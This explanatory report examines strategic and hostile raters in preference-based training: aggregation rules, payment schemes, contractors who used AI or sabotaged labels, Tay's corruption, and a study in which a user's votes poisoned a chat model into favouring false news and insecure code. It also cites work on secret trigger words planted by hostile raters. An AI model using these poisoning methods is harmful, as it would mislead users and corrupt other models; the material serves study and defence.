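The average per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With five raters and 100 weekly rounds, it is at most 0.27. This guarantee is not useful, because a developer who ignored the raters and entered 0.5 every time would have a squared error of only 0.25. Bringing the limit down to 0.05 would take about 2,900 rounds, or 56 years. The method may do much better than its guarantee. In a simulation with randomly generated opinions and outcomes, the weights of five raters came to reflect their accuracy over 100 rounds. But a new rater could take a long time to catch up with an established one. With α at 0.12, it takes about 370 rounds if the newcomer starts with a tenth of the established rater's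 weight and their average squared errors are 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

A larger problem is that the proof assumes raters want weight for its own sake. A rater with an agenda wants to use her weight. She could forecast honestly until a question she cares about comes up, then report 0 or 1 and lose some weight that she may no longer need. In the last round, she would lose nothing by lying. Raters' motives also matter for the median, which is strategyproof only if they care about the result. Hao and Duan's analysis shows that if raters care only about having their own report chosen as the median, they all do best to give the same number, whatever they believe.

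The method also rewards raters for predicting what customers will like, which may differ from what the raters like. Suppose a rater prefers terse replies but knows that 80% of customers prefer warm ones. She keeps the most weight by reporting 0.8 for the warm reply instead of her own taste. A developer might welcome good forecasts of what customers want, but raters with unusual tastes would gradually lose influence.

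Finally, the developer needs an outcome to check the reports against. The 2026 follow-up covers only questions with a factual answer, such as whether a road was congested, which the platform can later verify using nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. In it, Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk have no such check. A developer also has no outcome to check against when asking raters which of two condolence messages is kinder.

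Both papers mention one real case of misreporting, and it comes from weather forecasting rather than from rating a chatbot's answers. Forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, which is known as "wet bias". Hao and Duan interpret this as an attempt to gain influence over the final forecast, but forecasters might also do it because people mind getting caught in unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

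### Strategyproof rules as menus

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia look for rules that need neither money nor a later check. They first describe a model by its effect on people. As in Kleine Buening and colleagues' theory, a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Each question has two possible answers. For each question, they subtract the second answer's features from the first's, then multiply the result by the model's probability of picking the first answer minus one half. The model's impact vector is the average of these products over all the questions that users will ask.

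Suppose users ask two questions equally often, and the features are brevity and warmth.

- On one question, answer A is 2 units briefer than B but 1 unit colder. The model picks A 90% of the time, which is 0.4 more than a coin toss, so this question contributes 0.8 of brevity and −0.4 of warmth.
- On the other, A is 2 units warmer than B and equally brief. The model picks A 75% of the time, which contributes 0.5 of warmth.

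The average is an impact vector of 0.4 for brevity and 0.05 for warmth. Someone with a weight of 1 on brevity and 2 on warmth gets 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.5 more from this model than from one that picks answers at random. Two models with the same impact vector are equally good on average for each person, even if they answer individual questions differently. Choosing a model therefore amounts to choosing one of the achievable vectors, and economists already know a good deal about such choices.

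Barberà and Peleg showed in 1990 that strategyproof rules work like menus, and Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt their result to impact vectors. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each participant's menu depends only on the other people's reports and an honest report always gets her the item she likes best on that menu.

Suppose two of the three raters who disagreed about bluntness report 2 and 5. Under the median, the third can get any result from 2 to 5 by changing his report. He wants 8, and an honest report gets him 5, the best item on his menu. Under the mean, his menu runs from 2.33 to 5.67. An honest report still gets him 5, but he could get 5.67 by exaggerating, so he has a reason to lie. VCG payments work the same way, except that the menu has prices. Ana could have brief letters for $40, medium ones for $20 or detailed ones for nothing, and her own report could not change those prices.

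The menu test helps developers check a rule, but not construct one. Nobody has yet found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules, even for lotteries over a limited number of options. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study two kinds of rule that they can show are strategyproof.

### Voting on each question or drawing a person at random

A developer can treat every question as a separate vote between two answers. It uses each participant's reported weights to work out which answer she would choose, and ignores how strongly she prefers it. It can then pick the winner by majority vote, or by any other method in which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win and an answer that gets every vote always wins.

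As with the median method's vote on each feature, participants gain nothing by exaggerating or by voting against their own preferences. They also cannot accept a loss on one question to gain on another, because each question has its own vote. A single model may be unable to follow every vote exactly, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it can match the impact vector the votes would produce, or come as close as the developer likes. On average, everyone then does as well as if the model had followed every vote. The developer needs to know in advance roughly which questions users will ask.

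Random dictatorship is a special case in which the developer gives each participant a fixed chance of being drawn, draws one and follows that person's preferences. Suppose the raters who want a bluntness of 2, 5 and 8 each have a one-in-three chance. The third rater's report matters only if he is drawn, and then the model will be exactly as blunt as he asked. Reporting 10 would give him 10 when he wants 8. Lying therefore can't help him, and he can see this without knowing anything about the other raters.

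Instead of letting one person decide how the whole model behaves, the developer could draw a new person for every question, or train a single model that varies its answers so that everyone gets the same average benefit. If 70% of participants would choose answer A, a fresh draw for each question produces A 70% of the time. Many developers would dislike this, because if one participant in a hundred wants insulting replies, about one reply in a hundred will be insulting. The rule is also vulnerable to fake accounts, since each one gives its owner an extra chance in the draw.

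Ordinary RLHF can work much like a random draw among raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled comparisons, on the same mix of questions that users will ask, has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying her choice. If the raters were perfectly consistent and each labelled the same share of every question, this would be a random dictatorship. Real raters are inconsistent, so they can still gain by exaggerating. The result also assumes that the finished model varies its answers as much as its raters do. If the developer trains it to give the highest-scoring answer more consistently, the equivalence no longer holds, and the incentives of the Borda count can return.

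### What the random draw costs

A random draw loses some social welfare because it ignores how much people care. Its guarantee of 1/k of the best achievable welfare holds only if nobody's reward is negative. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so people can lose as well as gain. They prove that a random draw can then achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

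With the college applicants, for example, a random draw includes the Pell Grant information only 20% of the time, because only 20 of the 100 students want it. The students as a group would do better if the developer tossed a coin without consulting them, since that would include the information half the time.

To see how common such cases are, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four existing datasets of people's choices. Participants had decided which of two patients should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which chatbot reply was better, and which group of people or animals to save in a trolley problem. The researchers fitted weights to each participant's choices, then compared a draw in which everyone has the same chance with the policy that maximises social welfare.

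| Decision | Social welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

A margin of 60 points means participants split 80 to 20 on an average question. The loss is larger where people are more divided, because the draw is more likely to pick someone who disagrees with the majority.

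These losses are substantial but far from the worst case. With the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, the 1/k limit would be 0.04% of the best achievable welfare, but the random draw kept 74%. With the 19 people in the food data, the limit would be about 5%, and the draw kept 69%. Small groups with very strong preferences, opposed by a large, lukewarm majority, do not dominate any of the four datasets.

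The trolley figure is the least reliable. The last column shows how often the fitted weights predicted held-back choices, and 60.1% is not much better than guessing. Weights that poor probably make people look more divided than they are, which would inflate the loss. The method's measure of strength of feeling is also flawed, because people who choose consistently get larger weights and so count for more than people who hold the same views but waver.

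The comparison also assumes that everyone would report honestly under the welfare-maximising policy. If people gamed that policy, it would achieve less than 100%, and switching to a random draw would lose less welfare than the table suggests. How much less depends on how many people would lie, which these datasets don't show.

None of these papers reports that an AI laboratory has used VCG payments, accuracy weights or random dictatorship to train a model. Sun and colleagues describe their market for shared models as potential, and Hao and Duan describe current practice as simple averaging. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated their results from existing data, without deploying a chatbot. A laboratory could be using one of these rules without announcing it. But if a random draw would reduce social welfare by about a quarter, as in the chatbot data, a laboratory would have little reason to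 adopt one unless it believed that strategic raters were reducing welfare by more.

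## Paid raters who cut corners or pick the worst answer

Some paid raters have admitted to submitting judgements that were not their own. Most of them wanted to save time. One wanted to make the models worse, whereas raters in the theory misreport to get a model they like better. Developers can discourage both kinds of bad rating, mainly by checking raters' work and paying them according to the results.

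### What the contractors admitted

On 22 September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had fired several of them for using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and the accounts of three contractors, who were anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. They worked on different OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of them said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. The admission, the letter and Mercor's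 statement are good evidence that some contractors used AI to do the work. The number who did is much less certain, because the only estimate is one contractor's remark that "tons" had been caught.

It is also unclear how much of the AI use affected the ratings themselves. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), an article Cox published a week earlier, describes one of the projects. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. Much of this work is writing, and most signs that a contractor used AI are in the writing too. Reviewers look for repetitive words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. They are told not to use AI detectors, which are unreliable, and not to explain to contractors what made them suspicious. A contractor who writes her own critique but asks a chatbot which reply is better would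 show none of these signs, except perhaps speed.

Workers gave New Scientist similar accounts, which HuffPost Greece summarised in June 2026. "Alice" felt no guilt about using ChatGPT and said that only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. She blamed starvation wages and projects that end without warning. "Bob" had used AI before his employer promoted him to catch others doing it, and screenshots taken at random moments helped him do so. "Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she started asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and now she runs everything through one. Her current projects mostly involve inventing scenarios for training, so her case shows more about AI-written training material than about ratings.

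Some paid workers were already using AI to do their tasks in the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023 researchers asked 161 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, to summarise scientific abstracts, and gave them no instructions about AI. Using software trained to tell human summaries from AI ones, the researchers estimated that about 30% had used a language model. Summarising an abstract is far more tedious than choosing between two answers, so the share among raters could well be lower.

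Low pay is an obvious explanation, and there is some evidence for it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union survey may attract people with complaints, but this kind of pressure would give anyone a reason to hurry. Better pay may not be enough on its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily pays over $50 an hour, yet a reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Such guidelines also make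 it harder to tell a careless rater from one who is following an earlier version of the rules.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the rest of the remark as "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." Only this one anonymous person describes sabotage; the other contractors in these accounts describe cutting corners.

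None of this reporting measures an effect on a trained model. The danger is that a developer pays for people's judgement and gets a chatbot's. For example, one aim of Project Lily is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and a chatbot that favours flattering answers would be a poor judge of that. The more common worry is model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from text that other models wrote. That is the wrong worry for ratings, since the answers that raters compare usually come from a model anyway. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham also told New Scientist that collapse is a worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data would prevent it.

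### Whether one saboteur makes a difference

The saboteur's doubt can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose that 75% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two fitted scores is the log-odds of that share:

ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

If saboteurs flip 1% of the labels, A's share falls to 0.99 × 75% + 0.01 × 25% = 74.5%, and the gap falls to 1.07. The reward model still scores A higher, by almost as much as before. The table compares this with other kinds of bad rating.

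| Labels | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 75% | 1.10 |
| 1% random | 74.75% | 1.09 |
| 1% flipped | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 10% flipped | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% from an AI tool that always picks B | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% from an AI tool that always picks B | 45% | −0.20 |

The order of the two answers stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. So the saboteur was probably right about large projects. If 10,000 raters do equal amounts of work, one who flips every label lowers A's share from 75% to 74.995%.

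AI tools can do more damage because their errors may all favor the same answer. If the contractors who use a chatbot all use the same one, and it picks B, the reward model will score B higher once the chatbot supplies more than a third of the labels. This is an extreme case, since a chatbot would often pick the same answer as the honest majority. But hiring more people doesn't reduce the problem if the new ones use the same chatbot.

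The calculation also understates the harm when few people rate a topic, because a saboteur who supplies 1% of a company's labels may supply a third of those on her speciality. Suppose a developer can find only three raters for questions about Estonian tax law and uses the answer most of them pick. If each honest rater has a 75% chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. If one of the three always picks the answer she thinks is worse, that drops to 66%.

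A large pool doesn't help either if the developer fits a separate model to each rater. Each rater then has a full share of influence, so one who claimed to love rhymes could outweigh ten honest ones. The calculation also assumes that false labels are scattered at random, which isn't true when users all target the same behaviour.

### Why strategyproof rules don't address either problem

Under a strategyproof rule, a rater does best by reporting what she wants, and a saboteur who picks the worst answer already does that. By Kleine Buening and colleagues' definitions, she isn't misreporting, because her labels match her true reward function. Their median method would limit the damage, since a single hostile rater can seldom change a majority vote on any feature, but it would outvote an honest rater with unusual tastes in the same way.

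Careless raters fall outside the theory because it measures how well a rater does only by how much she likes the policy. For a contractor, a more realistic measure would be

satisfaction with the policy + pay − effort

If a paid rater will never use the model, her satisfaction is about the same whatever she reports. If she also gets the same fee for every comparison, her ratings don't affect her pay. Her options then differ mainly in effort, and clicking at random takes the least. To make reading the answers worth her time, the developer has to make her pay depend on how well she rates.

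### Test questions with known answers

The simplest way to do this is to mix in questions whose answers the company already knows, often called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how a rater would respond to such a bonus if she wanted to earn it with as little effort as possible.

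Suppose there are 100 test questions, all easy for anyone who reads them, and a rater needs 80 right answers to get the bonus. She reads some of the questions and guesses on the rest. If she reads 90% of them, she can expect a score of 95 and is practically certain to get the bonus. If she reads only 70%, she can expect 85 and still has a 93% chance. Since she can't tell which questions are tests, she reads only 70% of the ordinary ones too.

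Adding test questions doesn't make her work harder, because it makes her less likely to fail through bad luck. With 1,000 test questions and a pass mark of 800, she could read only 64% and still have about a 95% chance of the bonus. To get more effort, the company has to raise the pass mark or the bonus.

A strategic rater also makes the test a less precise instrument. If her effort were fixed at a level comfortably above the pass mark, the role of luck in the result would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, increased. But Liu, Cai and colleagues show that when she adjusts her effort to the test, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to

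1 / √(n × ln n)

even under the best possible contract. Going from 100 to 400 test questions therefore reduces it by a factor of only about 2.3. This matters to the company because people dislike gambling with their wages, so it has to pay them more when luck plays a larger role.

Test questions also need clear answers, because when opinion is closely divided, a rater who picks the less popular answer may have thought hard about it. The questions should look like the rest of the work, too. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using the comparisons where an existing reward model is most certain, perhaps with a final check by experts. In most of the six datasets they examined, they looked at the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain and found that its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They recommend at least a few tens of test questions, since raters can game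 a system with too few.

They tried this with 90 raters on Prolific and compared it with a common survey trick, an item that tells the reader which option to select. For each kind of test, they split raters into those who got every test question right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions. The difference was larger with the realistic test questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. This comparison can't show whether a bonus makes careless raters more careful.

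Test questions would quickly expose a rater who clicks at random or always picks the worst answer. A rater who reads everything but deliberately picks the worst answer one time in ten is harder to catch, because she can expect to score 90 out of 100 and will almost certainly get the bonus in the example. Raters who use AI tools would probably do very well, because questions on which a reward model is certain are likely to be easy for a chatbot too.

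### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Many comparisons have no known correct answer. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for such cases that base a rater's pay on how her reports fit with other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a rule for comparisons that pays a rater for agreeing with one colleague and fines her for agreeing with another. Paying only for agreement would not work well, because raters could all agree to pick the first answer every time.

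Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C. Maya compares A with B, Leo compares C with B, and Ravi compares C with A. Maya's payment in dollars is

x × y − x × z

where

- x is 1 if Maya picks A over B, and −1 if she picks B;
- y is 1 if Leo picks C over B, and −1 if he picks B;
- z is 1 if Ravi picks C over A, and −1 if he picks A.

The rule works because Maya's opinion is a clue to what the others will think. If she finds A better than B, then A is probably fairly good and B fairly poor, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose the three answers are equally likely to come in any order of quality, and each rater recognises the better of two answers 80% of the time. If Maya finds A better than B, her prospects are as follows.

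| What Leo and Ravi pick | Chance | Payment if she reports A | Payment if she reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo picks C, Ravi picks A | 28% | $2 | −$2 |
| Both pick C, or neither does | 56% | $0 | $0 |
| Leo picks B, Ravi picks C | 16% | −$2 | $2 |

If the rater is honest, she can expect to earn 0.28 × 2 − 0.16 × 2 = $0.24. If she lies, she can expect to lose $0.24, and if she clicks at random, she can expect to earn nothing. The company could add $2 to every payment so that nobody owes it money.

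Chen and colleagues prove that a rater earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. They also prove that raters can't earn more by all adopting some other strategy, though they would earn the same if they all reported the opposite of what they think. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be the best choice whatever the others report. If Leo and Ravi both click at random, Maya's expected payment is zero even if she is honest.

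Their proof assumes that raters want only money, so it ignores effort and any wish to distort the ranking. Still, the example suggests how the payments would affect both kinds of bad rater. Reading the answers is worth $0.24 more to Maya than clicking at random, and the company can multiply the payments until the difference covers her time. Chen and colleagues think the rule could be extended to cover a simple choice between working and not working. A saboteur would lose $0.48 each time she picked the worse answer, which might or might not deter her.

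But the rule would make AI tools more attractive to raters. If Maya has a chatbot that picks the better answer 90% of the time, she can expect to earn $0.32 by copying it, more than by using her own judgement. If all three raters copy the same chatbot, and its choices always fit a single ranking, each can expect about $0.67. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each rater's only information is her own impression of the answers.

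The payment rule may also reward raters with minority tastes for misreporting. Chen and colleagues assume that raters are broadly alike, which they consider reasonable for judging the quality of chatbot answers but doubtful for political opinions. In their example, people rank the features of a phone. Someone who loves new technology might do better by misreporting if her payment depends on two people who mainly want a cheap phone that is easy to use. A developer who used this rule on divisive subjects might therefore be paying people to hide their disagreements.

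Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data from 249 Japanese women who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. With their real rankings, more than 75% of the women would have received a positive payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A woman who answered at random while the others gave their real rankings would usually have earned less. To fit their assumptions, the researchers had picked women of similar age and region who had spent more than five minutes on the task, although they report that the rule also worked in more varied groups. Nobody was paid under the rule, so the test can't show whether the payments would make people more honest or careful.

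Companies often prefer to pay a fixed bonus to every rater whose score passes a threshold, because it is easier to budget for. Such a bonus can remove the incentive to rate honestly, since a rater then cares about her chance of passing and not about her average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proposes scoring rules under which an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given threshold, provided the other raters are honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score.

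That protection can make scores a less accurate measure of who rates well. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes a rule for complete rankings that offers the same protection and scores raters by how many pairs of items they put in the same order as a colleague. In tests on simulated rankings and the sushi data, the scores still reflected the quality of people's reports. These results are encouraging for the rule's design, but the tests didn't observe paid raters responding to it.

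### Spotting careless raters from their choices

A company can also check for carelessness by showing a rater the same comparison twice. If a careful rater has a 90% chance of picking A each time, she will give the same answer twice in 82% of cases, while someone clicking at random will do so in half. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) develops this kind of check for preference data. It doesn't work on comparisons that a careful rater finds evenly balanced, and it would miss a saboteur who reliably picks the worst answer, because those picks would be consistent.

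Companies can't easily use repeats or test questions with ordinary users, who write their own prompts and have no duty to rate carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more often than not, while people who click at random should pick each about equally often. They describe a user's chance of picking the stronger model's answer as

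0.5 + attentiveness × (share − 0.5)

where attentiveness runs from 0 to 1, and the share is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If the share is 70%, someone with an attentiveness of 0.5 would pick the stronger model 60% of the time. The company can estimate the share by asking experts to label a few dozen comparisons. It then works out how attentive each user probably is, and trains only on the labels of those who seem attentive enough. Cai and Li report that filtering the data in this way improved the models trained on it.

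The method needs many choices from each user. Someone who picked the stronger model 12 times out of 20 could almost as easily be a random clicker as a careful user. After 200 choices the difference is usually clear, because a careful user would have picked the stronger model about 140 times and a random clicker about 100. The filter would also remove the labels of most saboteurs, who would pick the stronger model less than half the time. But a thoughtful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look just as careless, and the filter would remove her labels too.

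## Users who set out to change a chatbot through its feedback

A user who wants to plant one false claim could get past a filter for careless users by rating every other reply carefully. Unlike a contractor, she also chooses which subjects to ask about and how many replies to rate. Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is poor evidence about ratings because its users never rated anything. A laboratory experiment from 2025 is more relevant, though it involved no real users.

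### What users did to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on 23 March 2016 and suspended it 16 hours later. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians. A few hours after launch, someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged others to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets before the suspension, including some that denied the Holocaust.

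Many of Tay's worst tweets took no skill to produce. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to draw the chatbot into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user started a game called "repeat after me", and Tay repeated the remark. Other people sent a photograph of Hitler to a feature that circled faces and added a caption. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also concluded from a search through Tay's tweets that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

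Microsoft apologised on 25 March and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It didn't say what the vulnerability was. Alex Kantrowitz, who reported the story for BuzzFeed, said in a WCLK radio interview, *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), that Microsoft had programmed the repeating game itself. That seems likely, but Microsoft never publicly confirmed it.

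### How much Tay learned from them

Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning, so those tweets don't show that users changed the model. A few other tweets are harder to explain. When a user in the middle of an ordinary chat asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that its writer teased Tay about its taste in pop music and got back an obscene claim about Taylor Swift.

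BuzzFeed News and IEEE Spectrum both report that Tay picked up hateful language from users and began to produce it unprompted. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems that Microsoft helped write, lists the case as poisoning and says that Tay used its conversations as training data.

But Tay could also have picked up such language before its launch. *TayAndYou*, a sceptical analysis by the machine-learning researcher Smerity, shows that one of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a message from a month earlier. He thinks most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were near copies of old messages, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. He had no access to the model either, and he gives only one example.

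To settle whether Tay learned from users, someone would have to trace a phrase from a user's message to a later tweet that nobody had asked for, and check that the phrase wasn't in the original training data. None of these accounts does so. Tay's opinions were also inconsistent. The Verge found that within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also said it loved feminism. This looks more like a program reusing pieces of other people's sentences than one that users had taught a new opinion. Tay may well have learned from its attackers, but the public evidence establishes only that it repeated what they said.

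A strategyproof rule wouldn't have helped Microsoft, because the company wasn't combining anyone's preferences and the trolls asked openly for what they wanted. Microsoft could have removed the game in which Tay repeated what users told it, and filtered Tay's output more strictly. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but they evidently weren't enough.

### An attacker who can only vote

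Researchers have since planted unwanted behaviour in language models to see how much bad data it takes. In 2023, Wan and colleagues did it with about 100 examples in the data used to teach a model to follow instructions. The same year, Rando and Tramèr showed that hostile raters could plant a secret word that makes a model answer harmful requests. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found that corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to attack direct preference optimization, the method that skips the reward model, while older methods required at least 4%. Souly and colleagues (2025) corrupted the text that a model learns from before anyone rates its answers, and needed about 250 documents for both a small model and one twenty times larger.

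In most of this work, the attacker could add or alter training examples directly. An ordinary user can't do that, because the chatbot writes the replies and she only votes on them. In 2025, researchers at MIT found a way around this limit. A hypothetical attacker gets the chatbot to sometimes give a reply she has chosen, then upvotes it when it appears or downvotes the normal reply when that appears instead. If the company later trains on those votes, the chatbot may become more likely to give the chosen reply, even to people who never asked for it.

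They tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, using KTO, a training method that suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from single replies marked good or bad. KTO makes the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the standard test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. The researchers then questioned the trained model without giving it any of the attacker's instructions. In some tests the model chose between the attacker's option and one other, and in others it answered freely.

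| What the attacker promoted | Model picks it from two options | Model produces it in a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, described as real | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No clear change |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear change |
| Computer code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

The two figures for the animal come from two versions of the attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a company that checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

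The middle column is less alarming than it looks, because random guessing would pick the false option half the time. A score of 51% means that the model had stopped rejecting the invented animal, but not that it treated the animal as real. In free answers, which are much closer to how people use a chatbot, the model kept giving its usual answers about the animal and the news even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings came from the attacker. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, the false material appeared in 16% of free answers, but no single user of a popular chatbot could supply half of its feedback.

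The result for code is more worrying because 200 votes were enough to put the flaw into most of the programs the model wrote. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to teach it something new. If so, a user's votes are more effective at making an existing flaw more common than at teaching the model a new fact.

The training method matters as well. When the researchers switched to direct preference optimization, they reported about 11% for the choice between two options and 5% for free answers. They call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below 51%, and the same 200 votes would apparently pose a much smaller risk to a company that used this method.

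### Why other people's ratings may not drown out a rare claim

The financial news test also varied the amount of honest feedback, and the number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the total. A hundred false ratings measurably affected the choice between two options, and the model still picked the false news 73% of the time with 10,000 ordinary ratings added.

This result differs from the calculation in which one saboteur among 10,000 raters barely moved a score, because the honest raters there were judging the same answers as the saboteur, whereas the 10,000 ordinary ratings here were mostly about other things.

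Suppose a company trains on a million ratings, 200 of which come from a user who wants the chatbot to make a false claim. On a popular subject, 10,000 honest users might have rejected the same claim. The attacker then has 2% of the relevant ratings, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts the false answer below the accurate one by

ln(10,000 / 200) = 3.9

On an obscure subject, perhaps only 20 honest users have rejected it. The attacker has 91% of the relevant ratings, and the false answer comes out ahead by

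ln(200 / 20) = 2.3

In both cases, one in every 5,000 ratings is hers. The other 999,780 ratings in the second case are about topics such as recipes and homework, and they provide no direct evidence about the claim.

The MIT researchers offer a similar explanation, as a hypothesis they did not test separately. Each rating slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. The attacker's ratings all move them in the same direction, while ordinary ratings move them in directions largely unrelated to her claim and so don't cancel her influence. Honest ratings on other subjects could still help if they taught the model to prefer accurate answers in general, but they did not help much here.

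Which subjects are rare depends on what users talk about. The stock market was a rare subject in the experiment's data, but plenty of ChatGPT's users presumably ask about it, and some would downvote a false report of a crash. Users wouldn't downvote a false claim about a village dentist in the same way, but few people would ever hear it, so it would do little harm to anyone other than the dentist.

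### From a laboratory model to a company's chatbot

The experiment shows that one user's votes can, through training, change a model in ways other users would see. Whether this would happen to a commercial chatbot depends on several conditions the researchers could not reproduce.

- Nobody clicked a thumb. A program put together the attacker's ratings and marked each one as the attack required. The ordinary feedback appears to come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 did most of the judging.
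- The attacker usually had a tenth of the ratings. Even the most diluted test stopped at 10,000 ordinary ratings, and a popular product could collect far more than that in a day.
- The model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only a small add-on to it. Larger models know more, which might make them harder to mislead.
- The votes went straight into the model. A company might use them to train a reward model that it combines with other scores, or only to compare finished models.
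- Nothing stood between the attacker and the training data. A company can limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, remove suspicious ones and test the new model before release.

The researchers told major AI companies about the weakness before publishing. They acknowledge that they could not evaluate the companies' private safeguards, which might stop the attack completely or hardly at all.

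No company appears to have confirmed since 2023 that users shifted one of its deployed models by gaming the ratings, and no outside researcher appears to have demonstrated this on a deployed model. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up data, so users do have a way to influence a model. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that nobody has gamed the ratings successfully, because companies rarely publish what they train on and a false claim about an obscure subject could remain in a model for months before anyone noticed. Even then, it would look like an ordinary chatbot mistake. A campaign to change how a chatbot handled a prominent political subject would be much harder to hide, so the lack of a confirmed case is better evidence that no campaign of that kind has succeeded.

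### Limiting the damage or removing the incentive

Robust learning limits the harm that hostile data can do, rather than removing the reason to lie as strategyproof rules do. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker can tamper with a fixed fraction of the comparisons in any way, and look for a policy that stays close to the best one as long as that fraction is small.

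A rule can be robust or strategyproof without being both. Suppose a developer fits a weight on warmth for each of ten users and gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 5. If one of the users in the middle turns hostile and gets a weight of 1,000, the average jumps to 104.5. To make the rule robust, the developer could drop the highest and lowest weights and average the other eight, which gives 5 if everybody is honest and only 5.5 after the attack. But this rule isn't strategyproof, because the user with a weight of 7 wants a warmer model and can raise the result from 5 to 5.25 by reporting 9.

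Nobody gains by lying under the random draw, but a hostile user among the ten has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the result alone. The median does fairly well on both counts. It is 5 with honest reports, and in this example it rises only to 5.5 after the attack.

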